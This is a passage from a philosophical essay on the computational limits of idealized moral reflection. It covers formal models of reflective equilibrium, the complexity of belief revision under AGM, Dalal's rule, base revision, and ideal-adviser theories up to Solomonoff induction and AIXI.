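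In the paper's case C, Nora starts committed to all five judgments and has no view on either principle. Her commitments are consistent, but no single principle covers them. The weights are αA = 0.35, αS = 0.55 and αF = 0.1.

| Step | What changes | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her theory becomes W and d | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| 2 | She accepts W, rejects P and reverses a | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
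| 3 | Her theory drops d | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | She drops d as a commitment | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

In step 1, the theory contradicts her judgment about the deathbed promise, which adds 1 to the total for account. It also takes a position on P and W, on which she has no view, which adds 0.3 for each. The total is 1.6, so A is 1 − (1.6/7)², or 0.948.

She keeps d in her theory at step 1 but drops it at step 3 because the measures square the shortfall, so a further mismatch lowers the score more when there are already several. Dropping d always gains 0.011 in systematicity. At step 1, it would also raise the total mismatch from 1.6 to 2.6, for a loss of 0.030. By step 3, her commitments match the theory perfectly, so dropping d creates a first mismatch, for a loss of only 0.007.

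Nora ends up with no view on whether to keep the promise that makes no difference to anyone. Her theory doesn't conflict with keeping it. She drops that commitment, d, only because W doesn't imply it, and only by a narrow margin. With weights of 0.33, 0.55 and 0.12, she would keep d even though her theory doesn't explain it.

The other oddity is more serious. At step 1, the theory consisting of P and h scores exactly as well as the one consisting of W and d, so the procedure chooses between them by coin toss. If P and h are chosen, Nora ends up accepting P, keeping the deathbed promise, and refusing to break a lunch date to save a child. This state also scores 0.992, and both states are global optima. They agree on only one of the seven sentences, c, that she should visit her sick friend.

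### Why the process stops, and where it gets stuck

The process always reaches a fixed point. At each step Nora picks the best available option, and she keeps her current choice whenever it is among the best, so every change raises Z. She can therefore never return to a state she has left. Because there are only finitely many states, she eventually stops making changes.

But the fixed point may not be a global optimum, because Nora never changes her theory and her commitments at the same time. Suppose she starts with only two judgments, c and d. Theory P implies both, and she would score a perfect 1 if she accepted P and everything that follows from it. However, P also implies four sentences on which she has no view yet, which adds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to the mismatch. Taking c alone as her theory leaves out only d, which adds 1. So she adopts either c or d as her entire theory, depending on the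 coin, and then drops the other judgment because her theory doesn't imply it. She stays at the resulting score of 0.998 because moving to P would lower it until she had also accepted P's consequences, and the procedure evaluates only the next step.

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations on the seven-sentence network with random initial commitments, and the fixed point was a global optimum in 95% of them. In another 500 runs, they used four chosen sets of initial commitments and varied the weights at random, and the fixed point was a global optimum in 88%.

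They also define a stricter goal, a *full RE state*, which is a global optimum whose theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Of the fixed points that were global optima, 75% met this standard in the first set of simulations and 65% in the second.

### How much work a step takes

Nora can accept, reject or leave open each sentence, so n sentences allow 3^n sets of commitments. Her seven sentences allow 2,187. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) explain in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* that this growth limits the original procedure to small pools of sentences. Their *Summary* chapter gives a realistic example, Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of a 2008 paper by Judith Jarvis Thomson on the trolley problem, the question of whether it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The reconstruction has 25 sentences, which allow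 3^25, or about 850 billion, sets of commitments. At a million sets a second, checking them all would take about ten days for each step.

Revising commitments is easy once the theory's implications are known, even though the search space is large. Each sentence adds its own amount to the mismatch with the theory and to the number of abandoned initial commitments, and Z depends only on those two totals. A program can therefore take the sentences one at a time and keep a list of the pairs of totals it can reach. With 25 sentences, the mismatch has at most 251 possible values (0 to 25 in tenths) and the number of abandoned commitments has 26, so the list never has more than 6,526 entries. The whole step takes fewer than 500,000 additions.

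The number of steps isn't a problem either, because every change raises Z, and Z can take only a limited number of values. For 25 sentences, that number is about two million, since systematicity has at most 326 possible values. For n sentences, the limit grows roughly as n⁴, so the exponentially long searches that were a risk for coherence networks can't happen here.

Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best theory is computationally demanding, but they don't place the problem in a complexity class. Their definition of consistency is enough to do so. An argument with premises p and q and conclusion r rules out only the case where p and q are true and r is false, so it is equivalent to the judgment "not p, or not q, or r". Conversely, any judgment with three alternatives, "x or y or z", can be written as the argument "not x, not y, therefore z". Checking whether a theory is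 consistent with arguments of this kind is therefore 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. An argument with one premise is equivalent to a judgment with two alternatives, and checking consistency with such arguments is the easy problem that Nora's loan belonged to. Her network of promises has only one-premise arguments, so its implications are easy to compute, although a program still has to choose among the theories.

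A small extension shows that finding the best possible score is NP-hard too. It starts with any list of three-way judgments and adds a new sentence t. Each judgment "x or y or z" also gets its own new sentence u and two arguments: "not x, not y, therefore u" and "u, t, therefore z". If t is false, everything is consistent, since every u can be true. If t is true, the two arguments together require x or y or z. So t is consistent with the arguments exactly when the original judgments are consistent with one another.

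Now suppose t is Nora's only initial commitment, and account and faithfulness both have some weight. If t is consistent, she can take it as her theory, accept all its implications, and score 1. If it isn't, no theory can imply t, so she has to either give it up, which lowers her score for faithfulness, or keep it unexplained, which lowers her score for account. A fast way to find the highest Z would therefore be a fast way to solve 3-SAT. The problem lies no higher than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because a program could check the score of a guessed pair of commitments and theory by using an NP solver to work out what the theory implies.

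This worst case matters little for 25 sentences, because there are only about 34 million ways to label each one true or false, and a program can check consistency by listing them. Choosing among hundreds of billions of possible theories is a bigger obstacle, and it grows quickly as a reconstruction adds detail.

### Half a million simulations

Freivogel and Cacean tested how well the procedure works beyond the seven-sentence network. They compared the original model with three variants that make one or both of two changes. The first change replaces 1 − x² with 1 − x in all three measures, since Beisbart and colleagues hadn't given a reason for the square. The second makes the search local, so that a person can change her attitude to only one sentence at a time. In the original search, which they call semi-global, she considers every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at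 each step.

They generated 50 random networks of arguments for each of four pool sizes (12, 14, 16 and 18 sentences, including negations). Each argument had one or two premises. For each pool size they drew 20 sets of initial commitments, and they used 36 combinations of weights. With four variants, this makes 576,000 setups, of which 2,765 gave no result because they exceeded a limit on steps or branches. When options tied, the program followed all of them instead of choosing one at random.

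| Variant | Share of fixed points that are global optima | Share of global optima reached |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-global, squared (original) | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Semi-global, linear | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Local, linear | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Local, squared | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The middle column, which counts each distinct fixed point once, shows how likely a fixed point that someone has reached is to be one of the best. The last column shows how many of the best states the procedure can find. Even the original model misses about half of them, although the program followed every way of breaking ties.

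The original model's 0.76 is well below the 95% it achieved on the seven-sentence network. Averaging over many weights explains only part of the difference, because the shares were just 0.66 and 0.57 for the two combinations of weights closest to those Beisbart and colleagues used. So the high success rate seems to depend on their tidy network, in which two rival principles cover almost everything. Full RE states also became much rarer, making up only 9% of the original model's fixed points.

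Pool size matters most for the local variants, whose fixed points are less often global optima as the pool grows. For the semi-global variants, the share of fixed points that are global optima stays steady. The share of global optima reached falls quickly for the linear variants and, at most, slightly for the original. These trends cover only a narrow range of small pools, and Freivogel and Cacean warn against extending them to larger ones. The trends are still discouraging, because someone would need a local search for larger pools.

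Local search probably performs poorly partly because it can't adopt two principles at once. Suppose a conclusion follows only from two principles together. Adding just one of them makes the theory less simple without explaining anything new, so a person who changes one sentence at a time has no reason to add either. In line with this, the gap between the original model and its local version was wider on networks with more two-premise arguments.

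One exception is that the local linear variant reaches global optima about as reliably as the semi-global ones when systematicity has more weight than account. But how much weight a person gives to a theory's simplicity should not depend on which search her computer can finish.

The linear variants are also less attractive as ideals. Freivogel and Cacean prove that if account has more weight than faithfulness, the best states always have a perfect score for account, and if faithfulness has more weight, they always keep every initial commitment. This happens because each mismatch lowers the score by the same amount, however many there are. If dropping one unexplained judgment is worthwhile, so is dropping them all. Squaring the shortfall allows compromises between these extremes, which seems closer to how people weigh their convictions against a theory.

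### Several equally good end points

Cases like Nora's coin toss were common. In 58% of Freivogel and Cacean's setups there was more than one global optimum, and the average number was about five. With the squared measures, the average rose from about two when systematicity had little weight to 27 when it had a weight of 0.8. This is probably because every theory with one principle gets a perfect score for systematicity, whether it implies one sentence or twenty, so a heavy weight on this measure does little to separate such theories.

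The optima also tended to be further apart when faithfulness had less weight. Someone who gives little weight to her starting point can reach very different final views from it, but giving it a lot of weight may keep her from improving her views much. Philosophers have long argued about whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues point out that in their model the answer depends on the weights, and nobody has established what those should be.

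So it is hard to say what "the" result of reflective equilibrium is for a particular person. A random choice gives a definite answer, but it is hard to see why Nora should save the child only if the coin lands heads. She could instead accept only what all the best states have in common, but that would just tell her to visit her sick friend, and she didn't need help with that question. A third option is to treat the whole set of optima as the result, which would rule out some views without choosing among the rest. That would still be useful if the set were small, but a program would have to find every member, and even the original procedure misses about half of them.

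### Why communities rarely agree

If one person can reach several equilibria, the members of a group are unlikely to all reach the same one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, show that people can disagree after reflection even when they start with the same judgments. Philosophers usually explain such disagreement by saying that people started with different judgments.

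In their model, unlike that of Beisbart and colleagues, a person meets cases one at a time instead of surveying them all. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features in which a case can differ from the centre and still be covered. For some cases, the person has an intuition about whether to accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can move the centre, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or put off the case.

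Suppose Nora and her brother are each working out which promises are binding. They describe a promise by marking Y or N for whether it was made out loud, was made freely, was made to someone who relies on it, and is hard to keep, in that order. Both start with the central case YYYN, a spoken, free, relied-upon promise that is easy to keep, and count a promise as binding if it differs from the centre in at most one feature. They then consider NYYY, a hard-to-keep promise that nobody said aloud, and both feel sure that it is binding. It differs from the centre in two features, so they need to adjust their principle. Nora moves her centre to NYYN, and her brother moves his to YYYY. Each move changes only one feature of the centre, and both cover the new case. But the resulting principles disagree on 6 of the 16 possible cases, even though the two started with the same principle, considered the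 same case, had the same intuition and used the same strategy.

In the simulations, the cases had five features, which gives 128 possible non-trivial equilibria, and each community had ten members who didn't influence one another. When members started with different principles, they usually ended up with close to ten different equilibria. Starting with the same principle reduced this divergence, but members still tended to reach different equilibria. Having more intuitions increased the divergence, because two people can resolve each conflict between an intuition and a principle differently.

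Communities came close to agreement only when their members shared a starting principle, a way of dealing with conflicts, a ranking of features by importance, the proportion of cases they had intuitions about, and the order in which they considered cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried organizing the intuitions around a single feature, so that nobody had an intuition to accept a case that lacked it. This made agreement more likely only if members had intuitions on roughly a tenth of the cases or fewer.

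Some of this divergence may arise because Baumgaertner and Lassiter never let anyone reverse a verdict on a case, a simplification that guarantees each person reaches an equilibrium. They argue that this favours the method, since people who could reconsider might never settle. But it also makes early accidents permanent. If Nora and her brother could reopen old cases or talk to each other, they might notice that they had moved in different directions for no particular reason. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities agree, much of that agreement comes from interaction between people.

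### A probabilistic version

Another way to make reflective equilibrium precise is to define only the end state, without specifying how to reach it. Dellsén's *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium* treats a person's judgments as *credences*, degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and her theories as claims she *accepts*, meaning she is willing to use them as premises. The question is then which claims someone with given credences should accept.

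The simplest answer, to accept everything with a credence above some threshold such as 0.75, doesn't work. If Nora has a credence of 0.8 in each of two independent claims, she would accept both, but her credence in their conjunction is only 0.64, so she would not accept that they are both true.

Dellsén instead compares *comprehensive* theories, which answer every question the person has about the topic. In equilibrium, her credences obey the laws of probability, and she accepts whatever follows from the comprehensive theory she considers most probable. Because her accepted claims all follow from one consistent theory, they can't conflict, and she also accepts everything they imply. If several theories tie for most probable, she accepts nothing, though Dellsén suggests that she could accept whatever the tied theories have in common.

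A person may therefore have to accept a claim she thinks is probably false. Dellsén sees this as an advantage, since philosophers often accept an implausible verdict about one case because they find the theory behind it convincing as a whole. But it also makes the result depend on how many questions she asks.

Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.7 in W and 0.3 in P. If her only question is which of them is right, she accepts W. But suppose she also wonders whether animal welfare matters and whether it matters how benefits are distributed. She is certain that the answer to both questions is no if P is right, but has no idea what the answers are if W is right. W now divides into four comprehensive theories with a probability of 0.175 each, while P remains a single theory with a probability of 0.3. So she accepts P, although she has learned nothing that counts against W. Dellsén allows for a stricter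 version, in which the winner must be much more probable than its best rival, and this might leave Nora accepting neither principle. The stricter version wouldn't help if the split were more extreme.

Using probabilities does not make the end state easier to compute either. With n yes-or-no questions, there can be 2^n comprehensive theories to compare. Even checking that credences obey the laws of probability is NP-hard, because it includes checking consistency. If someone is certain of each judgment on a list, her credences are coherent only if the judgments can all be true together.

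## Revising beliefs when new information arrives

The models of reflective equilibrium mostly rearrange judgments a person already has. Ideal advisers and extrapolated volition also give her new information, so they need a rule for what she would believe on learning it. A fact that fits with all her beliefs is easy to add, but if it contradicts them she has to give something up, and logic alone doesn't determine what. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, imagines a database containing four claims: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. Dropping any one of the four claims would restore consistency.

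### The AGM theory

The standard theory of belief revision comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is called AGM after their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, updated in July 2026) still treats it as the core of the field. The theory represents a person by a *belief set*, which contains everything that follows logically from what she believes. Nobody believes all of that, and the philosopher Isaac Levi interprets the set as what she is committed to believing. The theory therefore idealizes her even before she learns anything new.

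A belief set can change in three ways. *Expansion* adds a sentence and removes nothing. *Contraction* removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. *Revision* adds a sentence while keeping the beliefs consistent. To revise by p, a person can first contract by not-p and then expand by p.

She should also give up no more than she has to. To contract by a sentence, she considers the largest parts of her belief set that don't imply it. A part counts as largest if restoring any removed belief would make it imply the sentence again. There are usually many such parts, so a *selection function* picks the best ones, and she keeps the beliefs they all share.

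The resulting revisions obey six basic postulates, and every rule that obeys all six comes from some selection function. Three of them matter below. Under *Success*, she always accepts the new sentence. Under *Vacuity*, she gives up nothing if the new sentence is compatible with her beliefs. Under *Consistency*, her new beliefs are consistent unless the new sentence contradicts itself. The postulates don't determine the selection function, so they don't settle which claim about the swan she should give up.

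Success, the requirement to accept any new information, is the most controversial of the six postulates. It does little harm if the idealized person receives only true information, but someone who had to accept every claim she heard would be easy to mislead.

Contraction, the removal of a belief, also poses a problem for the AGM theory. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. If a reliable source later tells her that Cleopatra did have a child, the theory has her believe in both the son and the daughter again, because contraction left her with beliefs such as "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son".

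### Dalal's rule and the wording of beliefs

In 1988, Mukesh Dalal proposed a rule that measures the distance between two rows of a truth table by counting the questions on which they differ. When a person learns something, she takes the rows that fit the new information and selects those closest to a row that fits her old beliefs. She then believes whatever is true in all the selected rows. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) explains that this rule satisfies the six basic postulates and two further ones about learning several things together.

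Suppose Nora believes three things about her brother: he has applied for a job at the hospital (a), he has applied for one at the school (b), and he has some savings (c). She then learns that a and b are not both true. Her old beliefs fit only the row where a, b and c are all true. Six rows fit the new information, and two of them differ from her old row on only one question. He has savings in both, but in one he applied only to the hospital and in the other only to the school. Nora therefore ends up believing c and exactly one of a and b, even though the new information alone doesn't rule out that he applied to neither place.

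Another approach works with a *belief base*, the list of sentences she holds in their own right, without all their consequences. *Base revision* finds the largest parts of the list that are consistent with the new information, and keeps whatever follows from every one of those parts when the new information is added. The result depends on how she divides her beliefs into sentences.

| Starting point | After learning "not both a and b" | After learning "not a" |
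|---|---|---|
| Base {a, b, c} | c, and exactly one of a and b | b and c |
| Base {a-and-b, c} | c | c |
| Dalal's rule, from either base | c, and exactly one of a and b | b and c |

The two bases have the same consequences, but if Nora learns that a is false, she keeps b only if it is a separate item. Dalal regarded this dependence on syntax as a defect. Nebel (1992), in *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision*, replies that the way a base is divided into items can carry information about which sentences matter, as in a legal code. If two friends each told Nora about one application, an error by the first is no reason to doubt the second, but if one friend told her about both, she might reasonably stop trusting the whole story.

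Dalal's rule doesn't entirely avoid the problem either, because its result depends on which questions count as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. They then learn that the party won't support it. If the basic questions are what the party will do and what Smith will do, Smith still votes for the subsidy in the nearest row. If the basic questions are what the party will do and whether Smith will agree with it, she votes against the subsidy in the nearest row. An idealization that uses Dalal's rule therefore needs a privileged list of basic questions, and I don't see what would determine that list.

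### How hard one revision is

Deciding whether a person would hold a particular belief after a revision is NP-hard for every AGM rule. Suppose Nora's only belief is t, and she learns "if t, then L", where L is a list of three-part "or" statements about other matters. If L is consistent, the new sentence is compatible with t, so the AGM postulate of vacuity requires her to keep t. If L is inconsistent, the new sentence is equivalent to "not t", so the postulates of success and consistency require her to give t up. A program that could tell whether she still believes t could therefore tell whether L is consistent, which is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT.

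Most specific rules are harder than this. Eiter and Gottlob (1992) showed in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* that many proposed rules lead to problems that are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning they belong to that level and are as hard as any problem in it. Nebel proved the same for base revision.

*Base Revision Operations and Schemes* (Nebel, 1994) gives an example that shows where the extra difficulty comes from. Adapted to Nora's family, the example has two letters about her brother that cover the same 40 points. For each point, her base contains the belief that the first letter is right and the belief that the second is right. She then learns that the letters contradict each other on every point. For each point she can keep either belief but not both, so her base has 2^40 (about a trillion) largest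 consistent parts.

The base can also include the conjunction of all her moral judgments. She still believes this conjunction after the revision only if it is compatible with all trillion ways of choosing between the letters. Checking this means answering the question used earlier to illustrate the second level of the hierarchy, whether for every way the facts could turn out there is a consistent set of verdicts. Base revision is therefore at least as hard as that question. It is no harder than the second level, because a program could show that she loses a belief by guessing a consistent part of the base and using an NP solver to check that it is as large as possible and doesn't imply the belief.

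Dalal's rule is easier because it depends on one number, the smallest distance between a row that fits the old beliefs and a row that fits the new information. A program can find this number by using an NP solver in the same binary search that worked for the toy rule. One more query checks whether a given belief holds in all the nearest rows. The problem is therefore in Theta-2, and *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017) notes that it is complete for that class.

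### Restrictions that help

These are worst-case results, and the worst cases might disappear if people expressed their beliefs in a simpler language. The usual candidate is *Horn clauses*, which are statements with any number of conditions and at most one conclusion, such as "if x and y, then z" or, with no conclusion, "not both x and y". A program can quickly check whether a list of Horn clauses is consistent by starting from the known facts, applying the rules until they yield nothing new, and looking for a forbidden combination.

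Horn clauses don't make Dalal's rule tractable. Suppose Nora believes 1,000 claims and learns that certain pairs of them exclude each other. The nearest rows are those that reject the fewest claims, so finding their distance means solving Vertex Cover, which is NP-hard. Her claims and the exclusions are all Horn clauses with at most two alternatives, the form that made Nora's loan easy to analyse. *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* proves that revision by Dalal's rule remains complete for Theta-2 under both restrictions.

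Horn clauses help more with Marianne Winslett's rule for *updating*, which covers changes in the world rather than new information about an unchanged world. According to *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models* (2013), they lower the problem from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to the first. The first level still contains NP-hard problems, so this alone doesn't make the problem tractable.

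Base revision becomes tractable if the person also ranks her sentences without ties. Nebel gives the example of a detective who believes, from most to least firmly, that going to the beach in sunshine gives people a tan, that the sun was shining, and that the suspect went to the beach. The detective then learns that the suspect has no tan. A program goes down the list and keeps each sentence that is consistent with the new information and the sentences already kept. It keeps the first two and drops the third, so the detective concludes that the suspect lied. With 1,000 Horn clauses, this takes 1,000 quick consistency checks.

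*Cut revision*, from Nebel's 1994 paper, works with ranked groups of sentences. It keeps the groups from the top down as long as they are consistent with the new information, then discards everything else. Binary search finds the cut-off point, so cut revision needs even fewer checks. But if the detective also believed, least firmly, that the suspect owns a dog, cut revision would discard that belief too, although it has nothing to do with the tan.

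Both methods avoid the hard problem by requiring the person to rank their beliefs. Without a ranking, Nebel's hardness result applies. Even if the person ranks groups of beliefs, base revision stays at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when there can be ties within a group. But in ethics, reflection was often supposed to help the person decide which of two convictions to give up first.

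### One revision after another

Reflection usually involves learning many things. A belief set alone doesn't determine what a person would give up next, so theories of repeated revision represent the person by a ranking of the rows of the truth table, from most to least plausible. *Iterated belief revision* (2025), by Paolo Liberatore, compares several ways to change the ranking. *Natural revision* takes the most plausible rows that fit the new information and moves only those to the top. *Lexicographic revision* places every row that fits the new information above every row that doesn't. *Restrained revision* moves the same rows to the top as natural revision does, and uses the new information only to break ties among the rest.

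Suppose Nora believes her brother is in town, but she has no view on whether he has found work. She then learns that he has found work. Her beliefs after a further piece of news depend on the revision rule.

| Rule | If she next learns he is not in town | If she next learns he is not both in town and in work |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | no view on whether he has work | in town, without work |
| Lexicographic | he has work | has work, not in town |
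| Restrained | he has work | in town, without work |

Natural revision makes her forget about the job for no good reason. In the last column, lexicographic revision favours what she learned more recently, while the other two favour her older belief. Neither approach seems right in general, since the order in which someone learns two facts is often accidental.

The choice between these rules makes little difference to how hard a single step is to compute. *On Computational Aspects of Iterated Belief Change* (Schwind, Konieczny and colleagues, 2020) stores the ranking as a list of formulas, one for each level of plausibility. The revised beliefs combine the new information with the first level compatible with it, and a program can find that level by binary search. The paper proves that the problem is complete for Theta-2 under every rule that satisfies the AGM postulates in this setting.

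For a sequence of revisions, the number of queries may need to grow polynomially instead of logarithmically. Liberatore identified this complexity for many rules in 1997, and his *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) extends the result to sequences that mix different rules. In lexicographic revision, for example, if Nora starts with no beliefs, a program can work backwards from the latest thing she learned, keeping each earlier item that is consistent with those it has already kept. Each check depends on the answers to the previous ones, so there is no obvious way to skip any.

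Being able to discard old items would help her. Under lexicographic revision, she can forget an item if she has since learned it again or learned its parts separately. Liberatore's *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) studies how hard it is in general to recognize when an item can be forgotten.

Long sequences of revisions can be manageable in practice. Schwind and colleagues started with random formulas containing 4,048 yes-or-no questions and 12,144 judgments with at most three alternatives, and applied up to about 120 revisions. Each revision concerned 814 of the questions in one set of tests and 45 in the other. The number of levels in the ranking can double with each revision, so 120 revisions could produce more than 10^36 levels. In the tests, neither the number of levels nor the computing time grew very quickly. As the levels multiplied, each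 covered fewer rows, which made the checks easier, and many levels were empty. However, the formulas imitated the structure of industrial problems, and moral beliefs may be structured differently.

Questions about hypothetical learning can be harder. "If Nora learned p, and then learned q, would she believe r?" involves two revisions in a row. Eiter and Gottlob (1993), in *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions*, show that such questions stay at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy however long the chain of revisions is. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the chain can also contain negations, as in "if she learned p, it would not be the case that if she learned q, she would believe r".

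If there is no limit on how much a belief state can contain, repeated revision can simulate any computer program. Sauerwald and Beierle prove this in *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022), and it holds even under the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, the best-known requirements on how a ranking may change. So no program can tell, for every such rule and starting point, whether someone who keeps revising will ever come to believe a given sentence. For a fixed list of questions, however, there are only finitely many rankings of the rows. If a person is represented by a ranking alone and hears the same news over and over, a program could follow her until she repeated an earlier state.

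### Beliefs with no short description

Even if someone could carry out a revision, the result might be too long to write down. In *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2011) describe their earlier proof that, for most revision rules, the shortest formula equivalent to the revised beliefs can grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the original beliefs and the new information. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, meaning that its levels don't all become equal from some point on. Most complexity theorists accept this assumption, though it is stronger than P ≠ NP.

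The idea is to construct one revision whose result would answer every 3-SAT problem of a given size. In a version for belief bases with 100 questions, there are 1,293,600 possible three-way judgments. For each one, Nora's base contains both "this judgment is on the list" and "this judgment is not on the list". It also contains one long sentence, G, which says that every judgment on the list is true and so is an unrelated claim, t. The base is inconsistent, and revision restores consistency. Each largest consistent part specifies one list, and it includes G exactly when the judgments on that list are consistent.

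A row of the truth table that describes a list and makes t false conflicts with Nora's revised beliefs if the list is consistent, because those beliefs include G for that list, and G implies t. If the list is inconsistent, the row fits her revised beliefs. A short formula for those beliefs would therefore let a program test any list by checking a single row against it. Finding the formula might take a very long time, but the same one would work for every list about 100 questions. In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if such short aids existed for every problem size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

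So writing out a person's full beliefs after each step of a long reflection may be impractical. A program could instead store her original beliefs and a list of everything she has learned, which grows only by the length of each new item. But this record doesn't include her current beliefs, and answering each question about them may require another hard computation. An ideal Nora in this position could answer particular questions, but she couldn't give the actual Nora a readable statement of her views.

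Some rules avoid the problem. With strictly ranked sentences, the revised beliefs are the sentences the program kept plus the new information, so their description is never longer than the original sentences and the new information combined. The same is true of lexicographic revision if the person starts with no beliefs.

### Beliefs about "every" and "some"

These results all concern yes-or-no questions with finite truth tables. In full first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some", no program can carry out AGM revision for every input, whatever the selection function. The proof uses the same argument that showed revision to be NP-hard. Nora believes only t and learns "if t, then L", where L is now a list of first-order sentences about other matters. She keeps t exactly when L is consistent, and Church and Turing proved that no program can decide consistency for every such list.

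If L is inconsistent, a program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction, so Nora can learn that she has to give up t. If L is consistent, the search may never end. She could keep t unless the search finds a contradiction. She would then end up with the right belief about t in either case, but if L is consistent, she might never know that her belief is right.

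Moral principles often concern "every person" or "every act", but this doesn't always lead to undecidability. If Nora's principles cover only a fixed group of 50 people, she can replace "every person" with a list of their names. A principle about any three of them, allowing repetitions, then becomes 50³ = 125,000 statements. A program can in principle check these with a truth table, so the results about yes-or-no questions apply again.

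## Ideal advisers with full information

Theories of belief revision describe what a person would believe after one piece of news or a series of them, while ideal-adviser theories describe what she would want if she knew everything relevant. Philosophers have developed this second idea in quite different ways.

Roderick Firth's *ideal observer* (1952) knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly at the same time, favours nobody, and is consistent. It is not an improved version of any particular person. On Firth's account, an act is right if any such observer would approve of it.

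In Richard Brandt's 1979 theory, a person's own desires are rational if they survive what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, which means vividly and repeatedly calling the relevant information to mind. That information includes only what the science of her day accepts and what public evidence and logic support. If Nora hates lending money because an uncle once cheated her father, repeatedly recalling her brother's record of repaying her might remove the aversion.

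In Peter Railton's 1986 account, a person's adviser is herself, fully and vividly informed about her own nature and circumstances and free of errors in reasoning. What is good for Nora is what this adviser would want the actual Nora to want. According to Michael Smith's 1994 theory of reasons for action, Nora has a reason to do whatever her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual situation. That self has all the relevant true beliefs, no relevant false ones, and a coherent set of desires, so Smith's theory includes its own problem of making desires coherent. Smith expects all fully rational people to agree about what to do in a given situation, while Railton allows what is good for a person to depend on her nature.

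Between them, these theories make four demands on the adviser.

| Demand | Closest formal problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All the relevant facts | Learning as well as possible from evidence | Incomputable, though a program can approach it |
| Flawless inference | Calculating probabilities; planning with incomplete information | NP-hard even to approximate; PSPACE-complete or undecidable |
| Vivid experience of possible lives | No standard one | Perhaps impossible for a single mind |
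| A stable ranking of those lives | Whether the order of experience affects the ranking | No single answer, if it does |

The formal results fit least well where philosophers grant the adviser her knowledge, as Firth, Railton and Smith do, because she then has nothing to estimate. In their theories, the results describe the task of anyone else who tries to work out what the adviser would want. In Brandt's theory, they come closer to describing the adviser's own task, because the adviser's information includes whatever the public evidence supports.

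### Learning as well as possible from evidence

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a formal ideal of learning. Observations form a string of symbols, and every program whose output begins with that string counts as a hypothesis. A program of L bits has weight 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its weight. Suppose only two programs fit the brother's record with loans. One has 10 bits and predicts that he will repay the next loan, and the other has 13 bits and predicts that he won't. The first program therefore has 8 times the weight of the second, and the chance that he repays is 8/9, or about 89%.

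Solomonoff's method predicts very well when a computable process generates the data. If a predictor who knew that process would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E errors plus some multiple of √E (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of AIXI*). But no program can compute exactly the weights the method gives its hypotheses, because some hypotheses run forever without printing another symbol, and no program can recognize all of those.

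A program can still approach the right weights by running every hypothesis for longer and longer. A function is *limit computable* if some program produces a series of guesses that converges on the right answer. Whether a given program ever halts is limit computable, because an adviser can answer "no" until she sees it halt and "yes" from then on. She changes her answer at most once and ends up right, but while her answer is "no" she can't tell whether it is final. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that limit computability is the highest level of difficulty that an ordinary computer can approach in this way.

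An adviser has to choose as well as predict. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, combines a version of Solomonoff's predictor with a search for the actions that bring the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter prove that no program can implement AIXI. If one could, another program could simulate it and create a world that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and the maximum reward forever once it does anything else. In that world, AIXI's expected reward from following its own policy would fall almost to zero, while deviating would still have a fixed positive expected value. Its policy would then not be the best one, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

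AIXI as Hutter originally defined it for an unlimited future is not even limit computable, at least for some choices of the programming language used to measure the length of hypotheses. Ties are one obstacle. Suppose two careers are both worth exactly 10 to Nora, but the adviser's estimates for the second run 10.1, 9.99, 10.001, 9.9999 and so on. If the adviser always recommends whichever looks better, she will keep changing her recommendation forever. If she switches only when the other career looks better by more than 0.05, she eventually settles, and her final recommendation is at most 0.05 worse than the best.

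The other obstacle is that the original definition counts only rewards in futures that never end. The agent would therefore choose a tiny reward, after which the world continues forever with no further rewards, over a large reward after which the world ends. Leike and Hutter change the definition so that every reward counts. The corrected agent has a limit-computable version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds another limit-computable agent, with a weaker guarantee that applies only in the long run.

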